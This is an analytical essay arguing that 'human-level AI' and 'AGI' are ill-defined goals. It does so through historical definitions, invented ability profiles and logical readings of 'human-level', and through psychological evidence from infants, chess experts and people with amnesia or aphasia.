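# Why "human-level AI" is an ill-defined goal, and what a target for AI should specify

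## What people have meant by "human-level AI"

"Human-level AI" means artificial intelligence that matches human ability. Researchers use the phrase for a long-standing goal of their field, while companies and journalists use it for a milestone that some of them think has already been reached. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) thinks the hope of human-level performance attracted most researchers to AI in its first sixty years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, is another name for much the same goal. People who use either term often don't specify which humans and which abilities they mean.

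The omission starts to matter when a machine is good at some things and bad at others. Suppose a system multiplies twenty-digit numbers in an instant and converses well on most subjects, but cannot find a named toy in a full box and hand it over, which many two-year-olds can do. Knowing only that the goal is "human-level" AI, we can't decide whether the system's arithmetic makes up for its failure with the toy. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy (2007) described the AI of his day in roughly this way. He wrote that programs had some abilities that children develop only as teenagers, while "some abilities possessed by two year olds are still out".

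### From Turing to AGI

The question of how to compare machines with people is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Alan Turing (1947) described to the London Mathematical Society the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed but nobody had yet built. He closed by asking for "fair play" when people test machines for intelligence. People forgive a mathematician who blunders while trying out a new method, he said, but they would probably show a machine no mercy. He added that mathematicians have had a long training, so nobody should expect an untaught machine to work everything out for itself.

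Three years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". The paper also introduced the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation.

McCarthy was one of four researchers whose 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name. Half a century later, he wrote that AI does aim at human-level intelligence, and that the ultimate effort is to make programs that "solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans". He did not list the problems or say which humans he meant, though elsewhere he narrowed the goal to the problems a useful robot would face. He also admitted that nobody yet had a solid definition of intelligence that didn't depend on comparison with people, which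 partly explains why the comparison has lasted.

Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI and needed a title. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and someone later pointed out that Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 article. People who used the new term still compared AI with humans. As quoted in the compilation *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", and in 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI meant a system that works "at human level, in many fields".

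Some specialists have rejected one term in favour of the other, and some have avoided both. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote a questionnaire for AI experts in 2014, they deliberately avoided both the notion of a general "human-level" and the term "AGI". In 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed that people retire "AGI" and go back to "human-level AI", arguing that human intelligence is itself very specialised.

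By 2026 some people were announcing that the goal had been met. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Their title refers to "human-level intelligence", but their conclusion, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems that are "generally intelligent". In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of situation an illusion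 of consensus, in which a shared term makes people believe they share a goal.

### How well, in what way, how broadly

Some of the disagreement arises only because people confuse three claims. "Human-level" describes how well a system does something, "human-like" describes how it does it, and "general" describes how wide a range of things it can do. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) describes human-like and human-level intelligence as "logically independent". This is correct, and breadth is independent of both.

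The chess programs that McCarthy knew played at grandmaster level, but they used fewer of the intellectual mechanisms that human players use and far more computation. He looked forward to "human-level chess programs" that would need less computation. He also used "human-level" for the ultimate aim of the whole field, so even in his own writing the phrase doesn't imply breadth. Hasselberger and Lott (2023) make a similar point in *Where lies the grail?* about AlphaZero, a program that beats people at chess, Go and other games. They say no one is tempted to call it as intelligent as a human being.

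An example in Turing's 1950 paper illustrates how a machine could resemble a person without performing well. In a sample imitation game, the interrogator asks the player to add 34957 to 70764. After about thirty seconds, the player answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. A machine that copied this performance would pass more easily for a person but would be worse at addition than a pocket calculator. This example concerns outward behavior, while Subasioglu and Subasioglu mean inner processes, but the same distinction applies. A program that added in the way people do in their heads, including their lapses of memory, would also add badly.

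In 2023, Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI performance and generality on separate scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the lowest performance grade, "Emerging", as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A system can therefore be general under this scheme, and even able to learn new skills, while doing everything about as well as a beginner.

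Of the three, McCarthy cared least about whether a machine resembles a human. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he tied intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether the doer is "human, or a Martian, or a mechanism". Most people who set targets for AI have followed him, and they have trouble specifying how capable a system must be and across how wide a range of tasks.

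Dropping the human comparison and aiming at generality alone seems unlikely to help. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight notions of generality in use in machine learning, including how many different tasks a system performs, whether it can be trained for any task rather than performing many tasks fixed beforehand, and whether it copes with data unlike its training data. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 to Morris and colleagues' simple division into "narrow" and "general" and proposed five degrees instead, but they still define the top degree by comparison with humans, as a system that can carry out the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. Hasselberger and Lott think this was bound to happen, because people got the idea of general intelligence from the example of human intelligence.

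### What a target has to state

A target specification states what a system must be able to do, precisely enough to tell success from failure. A target that compares machines with people needs to specify five things: the people compared, the competences, the conditions, the rule for combining results, and the threshold. "Human-level" specifies none of them. "Human" covers some eight billion people, from newborns to Nobel laureates, and "level" suggests that there is a threshold without giving one. McCarthy's fuller wording, "solve problems and achieve goals", indicates a kind of competence but doesn't specify the other four.

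The meaning of "human-level" depends partly on which people a machine is compared with. Turing reported in 1947 that Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had won games of chess by following rules of thumb, as a machine might, but noted that the skill of Shannon's opponents "is not stated". Researchers now address this problem with a human baseline, the measured performance of a sample of people on a test that a machine also takes. A baseline's usefulness depends on who is in the sample. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the subject average about 70%. A machine that scores 70% has matched those experts and far exceeded most adults, and either comparison could appear in a headline as "human-level". Researchers also tend to recruit people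 who are easy to reach, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, saying that any claim that a system performs at the level of a human lacks "a well-defined reference point".

A competence is an ability to do a stated kind of thing under stated conditions. Practising medicine takes many competences. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, had one of them, diagnosing bacterial blood infections from a list of symptoms, and within its limits it did better than medical students or practising doctors. It lacked most of the others. It represented only bacteria, symptoms and treatments, and, as McCarthy observed, had no representation of patients, doctors, hospitals or death.

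Testing a machine on one ability also does not reliably show whether it has others. A child who can repeat back a long string of digits tends to have other intellectual abilities too, so the test is informative about children. McCarthy noted that the task is trivial for a computer and that success at it is not evidence of any other ability.

Conditions such as time, tools, cost and training can change a result substantially. In ARC-AGI-3, a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to infer the goal without instructions in words. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the testers' standard software connecting the model to the test, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Anyone who asks how good Astra is at ARC-AGI-3 has to specify which software they mean, and whether a person taking the test may keep notes.

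"Human-level AI" can mean two things, depending on cost. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, separates AI that can reproduce what a human does at any cost and speed from AI that can replace a human because it is as cheap and works in the same situations. Its example is a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. The same money would pay a hundred thousand people a hundred thousand dollars each, so no employer would buy the system to save on wages, though it would still alarm governments. AI Impacts holds that the any-cost meaning is the relevant one for how people will respond to such AI and whether it would acquire resources by illicit means. The human-cost meaning is the relevant one for jobs, very fast economic growth, and legitimate AI development speeding up into an intelligence explosion.

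It is hard to say how long the second kind would take to follow the first, and AI Impacts gave no firm estimate. It observed that few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short wait, but also that an early system might cost more than that and be much slower.

Once a tester has chosen the people, competences and conditions, the results form an ability profile, with one score for each competence. The invented profiles below give scores out of 100 for the system with the toy-box problem and for an adult.

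| Competence | System | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying long numbers | 100 | 20 |
| Conversation | 90 | 85 |
| Finding a named toy and handing it over | 20 | 95 |

The same three scores give different results under different rules. A simple average puts the system ahead, 70 to about 67. If the toy counts double because the buyer wants help in a nursery, the adult wins by about 74 to 57.5. The system fails if it must equal the adult on every line, but passes if it only has to do so on most.

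According to AI Impacts, "human-level" is usually read by the every-line rule, which requires a machine to match people at every skill. Because machines improve unevenly, one that has caught up with people at its worst skill will be far ahead at many others, so the first "human-level" system will be superhuman. The effects people expect from human-level AI may therefore appear before any system qualifies. A different standard would require only that a machine be competitive with a person, strong in some skills and weak in others, but this needs a definition of "competitive". Companies already pay more for some machines than for an employee, and AI Impacts remarks that a microscope might be superhuman by that standard.

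The threshold sets how closely AI must match human performance. Suppose AI replaces all hairdressers by offering haircuts that are very cheap but slightly worse in some respects. If those haircuts fall below the threshold, AI could take over every human job without ever counting as human-level. If they meet it, the definition has to specify how much worse a haircut can be. A strict threshold also makes the result depend on the preferences of a small number of people. AI Impacts imagines a few diners who still prefer human waiters. If AI must compete fully with people in every useful skill, those diners alone would keep it below human level, even though their preference would make almost no difference to anything else.

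## Why the range of human abilities leaves the target undefined

Human abilities vary enormously. A newborn can't speak or hold a cup, while a few adults do research in quantum physics. Some people who once spoke fluently lose most of their language after a stroke.

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, and his colleagues called human-level AI an "ill-defined future goal" in *Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics* (Sloman, Wyatt et al., 2006). They still took the goal seriously, and most of their paper is about what reaching it would require. They didn't explain what makes it ill-defined, but the range of human abilities is a large part of the reason.

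### The argument in steps

1. Humans include infants, experts and people with impairments.
2. Their competences differ in kind as well as in amount.
3. So no one ability profile is "the" human profile.
4. To match humans, a machine has to match some profile, either a real person's or one that somebody has put together from many people's.
5. So "human-level" sets no target until someone names particular competences and says whose profile counts.

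Sloman's papers on other subjects supply material for the first three steps. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he urged researchers to collect the facts about what humans and other animals can do, "including infants, children, and adults, people with brain damage". He was attacking the word "consciousness", which he thought so muddled that researchers who use it to state a goal will never be clear about whether they have achieved it. A similar complaint applies to "human-level AI".

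That list leaves out experts, but Sloman included them in an earlier talk, *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996). He wrote of "enormous diversity" among humans and gave Newton, Mozart and savants (people who combine an extraordinary skill with severe limitations) as extreme cases. He added that a person's capabilities also change over time, as young children and ageing show. He was warning against assuming that all intelligent agents share one design.

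The argument depends mostly on step 2. Suppose a company promises a robot of human height. People range from about half a metre at birth to over two metres, but the company can still make the promise precise because all heights lie on one scale. It can pick a point on that scale, such as the height of the median adult, and anyone with a tape measure can check the robot. Abilities as a whole don't lie on one scale, so no single point can represent both a mathematician who can't cook and a cook who can't do long division.

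General statements about humans sometimes report what nearly everyone does and sometimes what a few people have done. "Humans walk on two legs" is true even though infants crawl, and "humans have walked on the Moon" is true even though only twelve people did so, in the Apollo programme. A machine that had to do what nearly everyone does would need to hold a conversation, while one that had to do whatever some human has done would also need to compose like Mozart. Step 4 is needed because someone might accept the first three steps and still take "human" only in the first sense, in which case a few exceptions perhaps shouldn't trouble an engineer.

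Angshul Majumdar uses the same argument in *The Relativity of AGI* to support his claim that "human-level" lacks a reference point. He notes that people differ in culture, upbringing, education and access to tools. He adds that the comparison needs a standard range of tasks, an agreed way of combining abilities, and a fixed allowance of resources, none of which has been settled. Majumdar proves several theorems in the paper, but he argues this point in a few sentences of prose. He concludes that human-level intelligence is a "sociological comparison" and can't serve as a definition.

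That conclusion is a little too strong. Human variation shows that the phrase doesn't specify a reference point, but someone could still choose one. Majumdar himself holds that a claim about general intelligence makes sense once someone has stated the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. A claim of human-level ability can become meaningful in the same way if whoever makes it also says which humans set the standard.

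### Four profiles

The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10. "Lasting learning" means retaining, weeks later, what one learned today. The mathematician has profound amnesia. She still knows the mathematics she learned years ago but can't retain anything new.

| Competence | Toddler | Typical adult | Mathematician with amnesia | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
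| Conversation | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Lasting learning | 8 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

On every row, the machine does at least as well as one of the three people. It handles objects as well as the toddler, talks as well as either adult, calculates as well as the mathematician and is better than she is at lasting learning. But it doesn't match any one person on all four rows, because the toddler and the typical adult are better at lasting learning and the mathematician is better with objects. Compared with the best person on each row, the machine falls short at handling objects and lasting learning.

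"Human-level" can be read in at least three ways, and whether this machine qualifies depends on which reading is used. Let M be the machine, h any person in the comparison, c any competence, and s(x, c) the score of x at c. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one".

| Reading | In symbols | In plain words | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork | ∀c ∃h: s(M, c) ≥ s(h, c) | At each competence the machine equals or beats somebody, perhaps a different person each time | Passes |
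| Whole-person | ∃h ∀c: s(M, c) ≥ s(h, c) | There is one person whom the machine equals or beats at every competence | Fails |
| Everyone | ∀h ∀c: s(M, c) ≥ s(h, c) | The machine equals or beats every person at every competence | Fails |

The patchwork and whole-person readings contain the same symbols in a different order, which changes the meaning. Similarly, a building can have a key for every lock without having one key that opens them all.

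The patchwork reading is extremely weak because a system could count as "human-level" while being worse than every human in the comparison. A system with scores of 6, 3, 0 and 0 would pass, because it matches the toddler with objects, in conversation and at arithmetic, and matches the mathematician, who can't retain anything, at retention. But each of the three people scores at least as high as that system on every row and higher on at least one.

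The "everyone" reading has the opposite problem, because none of the three people would count as human-level. It requires scores of 9, 9, 10 and 8, and none of them has all four. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) assume that people who want to build human-level AI have "the best" human intelligence in mind. They find it implausible that one person could be the best at every kind of problem, including moral problems, so "the best" must be an idealised combination of different people's strengths. They ask whether such a combination is coherent.

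For competences like those in the table, the target seems coherent enough, since an engineer can aim for 9, 9, 10 and 8 whether or not any human brain could manage all four. The doubt is stronger for traits that have no best value. Dietrich and colleagues mention personality, and it's hard to say how agreeable the ideal person would be, since a nurse and a prosecutor may need to differ in this.

The whole-person reading is a compromise with two advantages. Every human passes it, because everyone at least equals themselves, and no system can pass by matching a toddler on one ability and an amnesiac on another. But the result depends heavily on who is in the group. If we add a person with advanced dementia who scores 4, 4, 1 and 1, the machine equals or beats one whole person and now passes, although the machine hasn't changed. If the group is all of humanity, including newborns, a machine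 can pass with very little ability.

Other readings are possible. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, looked at how AI companies define AGI. Google's definition, for example, requires AI to be "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Fletcher and Khan observe that "humans" in such definitions could mean the best human at a given task, a random one or an average, and that some discussions compare AI with many people together or with all of humanity. If the comparison is with a random person, the answer is a probability. The machine has a one-in-three chance of equalling a person drawn from the table at handling objects, and no chance of equalling that person at everything. Matching humanity as a whole is harder than meeting any of the three readings, because people working together can build an airliner and no single person could.

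A definition of human-level AI also has to specify whether it counts what people can do now or what they could learn to do. Sloman drew this distinction for systems in general, and compared newborn humans with other newborn mammals. A newborn deer can soon run with the herd, which no human baby can do, but only the baby may grow up to be a physicist. Building a machine that matched a baby's present abilities would be a modest achievement compared with building one that matched its ability to learn.

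For a fixed group of people and a fixed list of competences, the three readings agree at the extremes. A machine that does worse than everybody at some competence fails all three, and a machine that equals everybody at every competence passes all three. This may be why, as Dietrich and colleagues remark, researchers can recognise failures without having clear criteria for success. The machine in the table lies between these extremes.

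### A machine that can't multiply

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asks readers to imagine testing an AI built by a prominent technology company. They ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that the system is a human-level AI, and that it can't do these things because most people can't. It adds that many people can't even work out 13 times 17 or name what they had for breakfast last Tuesday.

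The excuse sounds absurd, but it is hard to say why without first defining "human-level". The failures don't count against the system on the patchwork reading, because plenty of people would fail too, but they disqualify it on the everyone reading, because some people can multiply such numbers in their heads. The makers also assume that people would work without pencil and paper, though many adults who finished school would get 289,421 if they had them.

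The makers also chose to treat human ability as a ceiling, so a system that did better than most people would no longer be at the human level. Under all three readings in the table, it is a floor, and a machine qualifies by doing at least as well. Most people want a floor for a useful machine, but a ceiling makes sense for one that has to pass for a person, like the player in Turing's imitation game who gets an addition wrong.

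Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the story to show that human-level AI differs from AGI, because humans are not general intelligences. By his definition, an agent is general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. So if some possible agent could learn even one task that no human could, humans are not general.

He borrows an example of such a task from a thought experiment by Yann LeCun. Someone cuts a person's optic nerve and connects a device that shuffles its roughly one million fibres into a random but fixed order. LeCun is confident that the person would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation happened in infancy, because the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A program that makes no assumption about which pixels are neighbours would perform just as well with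 the shuffled image.

The reasoning is valid, but it depends on a very demanding definition. Someone who uses "AGI" for a system that can do whatever humans can do will reject that definition. It also has a consequence that matters more for "human-level" than for AGI, which is that humans differ in generality. Yampolskiy accepts this and says that only a tiny subset of people can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics. Yet his summary formula puts human-level AI at or below AGI, as though human-level AI were one level. If people differ in generality, the term covers many levels, and he needs to specify whose level he means.

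He also points out that people can't easily transfer their abilities to one another, whereas a single AI agent could in principle combine many programs. Such an agent could score 9, 9, 10 and 8 in the table above. It would be "human-level" under every interpretation, but its profile would be unlike any human's.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and incomparability

People who call the goal ill-defined may be objecting to any of three faults. These are worth separating because fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

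"Human-level" has several readings. Two people can agree on every score in the table and still disagree about whether the machine is human-level, because one is using the patchwork reading and the other the whole-person reading. They can end that dispute by saying which reading they mean.

"Human-level" is also vague, because even a single reading of it has borderline cases. If everyone agreed to compare the machine with healthy adults, they could still disagree about whether an eighteen-year-old with mild asthma counts as one, or whether a score of 8.9 matches a score of 9. People can stipulate a cutoff or tolerate the vagueness, as they do with "tall" and "bald". McCarthy thought that common sense requires approximate concepts, so vagueness alone needn't disqualify a goal.

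Incomparability is the hardest of the three to resolve. One profile clearly ranks above another if it is at least as high on every competence and higher on at least one. By that rule, the typical adult and the machine both rank above the person with dementia. But the rule ranks none of the six pairs formed by the four profiles in the table. Even the toddler and the typical adult are unranked, because the toddler is slightly better at lasting learning. A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked is called a partial order.

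More precise measurement would not help. Even if testers measured the machine's and the adult's scores to three decimal places, the adult would still be better at handling objects and at lasting learning, and the machine would still be better at arithmetic, so each would fall short of the other.

The machine and the adult are not equal overall either. If the machine's score for lasting learning rose from 3 to 4 and its other scores stayed the same, it would be better than before. If the original machine had been equal to the adult, the improved one should be better than the adult, but the rule still ranks neither above the other. The word "level" suggests a scale on which the machine would be above, below or equal to the adult, and none of these is true here.

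Averaging gives everybody a place on one scale, but the result depends on the weights, as it did with the toy-box scores. In *The Relativity of AGI*, the weights appear openly in the formula for an agent's generality:

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with tasks τ drawn from μ

Here Π(τ, A; B) is how well agent A does at task τ with resources B, μ gives the frequency of each task, and E is the average weighted by those frequencies. The scores alone don't determine which frequencies to use.

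Sloman preferred to rank less. In *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, he wanted researchers to state a robot's achievements precisely enough to be "at least partially ordered" by difficulty and depth. He was willing to turn them into numbers for some purposes, but warned that any such measure would "necessarily be misleading" because it reduces a complex evaluation to one dimension. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008), he suggested that people who compare designs should describe each design's strengths and weaknesses in various conditions, as the more useful consumer reports do.

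A consumer report is a good model for choosing between two machines, because a buyer can read about both and decide which faults to accept. It is less useful to someone who has promised to build human-level AI and has to say whether the work is finished, because that person needs a pass mark. The pass mark could be a minimum score for each competence, which avoids ranking whole profiles, but somebody still has to set the minimums.

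### The typical healthy adult

An obvious objection is that "human" in "human-level AI" means a typical healthy adult, not a toddler or an amnesiac, just as "human height" usually means adult height. Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* says that people who predict robots as smart as humans probably mean as smart as adults, not newborns or two-year-olds, and that those who share the futurist Ray Kurzweil's expectations probably mean well-educated adults.

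The reply is right about ordinary usage, and it removes a lot of ambiguity. If the typical adult is the only reference person, the person with dementia no longer affects the result, and all three readings give the same answer. The machine in the table fails because it scores 6 with objects and 3 at lasting learning, while the typical adult scores 9 and 7.

But the answer still depends on the list of competences, which the words "typical healthy adult" don't specify. If the list covers only conversation and arithmetic, the same machine passes when compared with the same adult. A company that sells a chatbot has an obvious reason to leave out handling objects, while one that sells household robots has a reason to include it.

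Schooling also makes a large difference. The adult's 5 for arithmetic presumably reflects years of lessons. An equally healthy adult who never went to school might score 2, and an accountant might score 8. For most of history a typical adult couldn't read, so a machine that can't read might have met the standard in 1500 but would fail it now. Sloman observed that a child of four or five can still grow up into almost any human culture. Adults have already acquired the languages and skills of particular cultures, so what counts as a "typical" adult depends on the time and place. Robohub's gloss moves from adults to well-educated adults, who are not typical of the world's population.

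Dietrich and colleagues doubt that a typical person has to exist. Their example is the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists often use to describe personality. Suppose a person counts as typical if they score within one standard deviation of the average on every dimension. If scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of people are in that range on any one dimension. If the dimensions vary independently, only about 15% are in that range on all five (0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15). With twenty independent abilities, the share falls to about one person in two thousand. Real abilities are somewhat correlated, so the true share would be higher, but adding competences to the list can only reduce the number of people who are typical in every respect.

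The typical adult can still serve as a standard. A tester can compare a machine with a list of averages even if nobody has exactly that profile, just as planners can use average household size even though no household contains 2.4 people. The tester should then acknowledge that the comparison is with a statistic rather than a person. Someone also has to decide whose scores go into the averages, which again raises the question of which people count.

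We also can't assume that "human-level" means the level of a typical adult, because people who discuss AGI often make a different comparison. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some current models may already have reached a kind of AGI. In support, she compared the coding ability of Anthropic's model Claude with that of the company's top software engineers. A typical adult can't program at all, so even a machine with no programming ability would match one at programming.

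## How human abilities differ and what most people share

The mathematician with amnesia is hypothetical, but psychologists and neurologists have studied real people whose abilities are about as uneven. Evidence from infants, experts and people with brain damage suggests that human abilities, unlike heights, don't lie on a single scale. If they did, "human-level" could name a point on that scale. The best evidence for a single scale is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

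### Infants and hidden objects

A single scale of ability seems most plausible for children, and IQ began as a scale for them. McCarthy explained IQ as the age at which children normally reach a certain score, divided by the actual age of the child who reached it. An eight-year-old who scores as well as a normal ten-year-old has an IQ of 125 (10 ÷ 8, times 100). The method assumes that children acquire abilities in roughly the same order, so that one age can stand for many abilities.

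But it can be hard to say when a child acquires even one ability. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months don't search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that, for them, an object stops existing when it goes out of sight. Other researchers suspected that the infants knew the toy was there but couldn't yet combine the two actions.

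In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) used a test that required infants only to look. She showed 24 infants, about four and a half months old, a screen swinging back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until it became familiar. Half of them then saw a box standing behind the screen. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where the two would have met. In the other, an experimenter secretly lowered the box out of the way, and the screen carried on through the space where it had stood. These infants looked at the apparently impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds, and at the possible one for 17.7.

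The other infants saw the same two movements without a box and looked at them for about equally long (15.1 and 16.2 seconds), so a preference for the bigger swing doesn't explain the result. Baillargeon concluded that infants know a hidden object still exists months before they search for one. When she tested infants between three and four months old, only those who had quickly lost interest in the moving screen showed the same difference.

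According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, psychologists still disagree about whether longer looking reflects real expectations about objects or could be produced by simpler features of the display. Researchers have also measured surprise by how much infants' pupils widen, with weaker results. In *Pupillometric VoE paradigm*, 18-month-olds showed signs of keeping a hidden object in mind, but ten-month-olds did not. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) tested 21 infants aged nine to ten months on several kinds of impossible event and found no clear general response, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect.

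A larger experiment favours Baillargeon's interpretation. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (2015), 110 infants aged 11 months learned more about an object that had just done something impossible than about one that had behaved normally. The infants seem to have noticed something odd about the object itself.

Even if Baillargeon is right, infants who pass her test can fail another that seems to require the same knowledge. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes nine-month-olds who find a toy in one place, watch someone hide it in a second place, and then often search the first place again. Yet eight-month-olds look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong place. "Object permanence" therefore covers at least two abilities, expecting an object to be somewhere and going to get it, so anyone who wants a robot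 to have object permanence should specify which ability they mean.

All of this is consistent with a single scale. Nearly every child develops both competences, and adults are better than infants at each. Infants could be low on the scale, and searching could require a slightly higher level than looking.

### What a chess master remembers

Adults differ partly because they have practised different things. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. The positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces each. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

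The experimenters also randomly shuffled the pieces in positions from real games. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players remembered fewer pieces from the shuffled boards than the beginner had from the real ones.

Chase and Simon explained this by supposing that everyone's short-term memory holds only about five items. A master who recognises a familiar group of four or five pieces can store the whole group as one item, and so can remember 20 or more pieces. Shuffling the pieces breaks up these groups. On this account, the master's short-term memory is no larger than the beginner's, but years of chess have filled the master's long-term memory with patterns.

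That result came from only three players, and later research has qualified it. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 samples, totalling 903 people, from chess, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts remembered random material from their own field somewhat better than novices. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that researchers may have left unpublished. At 0.29, differences in expertise account for only about 8% of the variation in recall. Sala and Gobet think that a few familiar groups survive the shuffling by chance and that experts are more likely to spot them.

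So expert memory is narrow, though a little less narrow than Chase and Simon's result suggested. This is only weak evidence against a single scale, because the beginner never beat the master at anything. To find a reversal, we would need to compare two experts, such as a chess master and a violinist. The chess master would presumably remember chess positions better, and the violinist would remember melodies better. We then couldn't say which of them had the better memory without specifying what they had to remember.

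### Losing one ability and keeping another

Stronger evidence comes from dissociations, cases in which a person lacks one ability while another stays intact. The best-known case is a man known as H.M. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat severe epilepsy. From then on he forgot events soon after they happened.

The psychologist Brenda Milner had H.M., a patient with amnesia, trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, a task everyone finds awkward at first. He improved over three days, though each day he didn't remember having done it before. According to *Learning to remember*, researchers later found intact skills in people with amnesia across a wide range of perceptual and cognitive tasks.

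*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* disputes the usual lesson of H.M.'s case, that skill and factual knowledge are separate. Milner's team told H.M. what to do each time, and he used that knowledge while he drew, which is a good reason not to say that he drew without knowing any facts. But he improved from one day to the next without relying on memory of the previous day, so the case still separates learning through practice from remembering events.

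H.M. also did well on intelligence tests. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at the age of 44 and 112 at 71 or 72 (the average is 100). The researchers compared him with a group of people with normal memories whose education, background and average IQ matched his. These people could have described the previous day, which he could not do. A machine with H.M.'s profile would therefore satisfy a company's promise of a machine "at the level of" a person with an IQ of 112.

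People can also lose much of their language to brain damage, a condition called aphasia, and still reason well. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two people, S.A. and G.S., who had extensive damage to the language areas of the brain. Both had great trouble with sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", where only the grammar shows who splashed whom. But they could still work out rules. In one task, they saw examples such as the list 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and had to guess the rule and test it on new lists. S.A. solved 19 of 25 such problems and G.S. 39 of 40, about as well as people without brain damage. On a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, S.A. scored 2.3 standard deviations above the average for people of the same age, which roughly one person in a hundred does, and G.S. scored 1.8 above.

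Larger groups of patients give a different impression. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports on 60 people who had had a stroke in the left half of the brain, 37 of whom had aphasia. When asked to put pictures in order to tell a story, people with aphasia scored 34.8% on average and the others 60.8%. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of damage. They suggest that inner speech helps people to reason.

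Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas that do other work, so one stroke often damages both. Controlling for the amount of damage doesn't fully answer this, because injuries of the same size can be in different places. They also consider dissociations more informative than associations, which seems right when the question is whether reasoning requires language. One person who reasons well with almost no language shows that an adult can do it, however many others have lost both abilities.

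Their evidence comes from only two people, both of whom had used language for decades before the damage. People may need language to learn to reason, even if they can later reason without it. Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf and encountered language only at 32, when she received hearing aids. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but badly on reasoning tasks, including the kind of pattern completion at which S.A. excelled. Her case is hard to interpret because someone who grows up without language also misses much else.

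People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, show roughly the opposite pattern to S.A. and G.S., who lost most of their grammar to aphasia but kept their ability with patterns. The syndrome causes severe difficulties with space and number and a mild to moderate intellectual disability. Yet in *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability* (Achimova, Musolino and colleagues, 2026), 32 adults with the syndrome scored close to the maximum on questions about the meanings of words such as "some", "all" and "or". A single scale could explain either pattern alone by treating the stronger abilities as easier, but to explain both, language would have to be both easier and harder than spatial reasoning. The comparison is rough, because the two groups took different tests.

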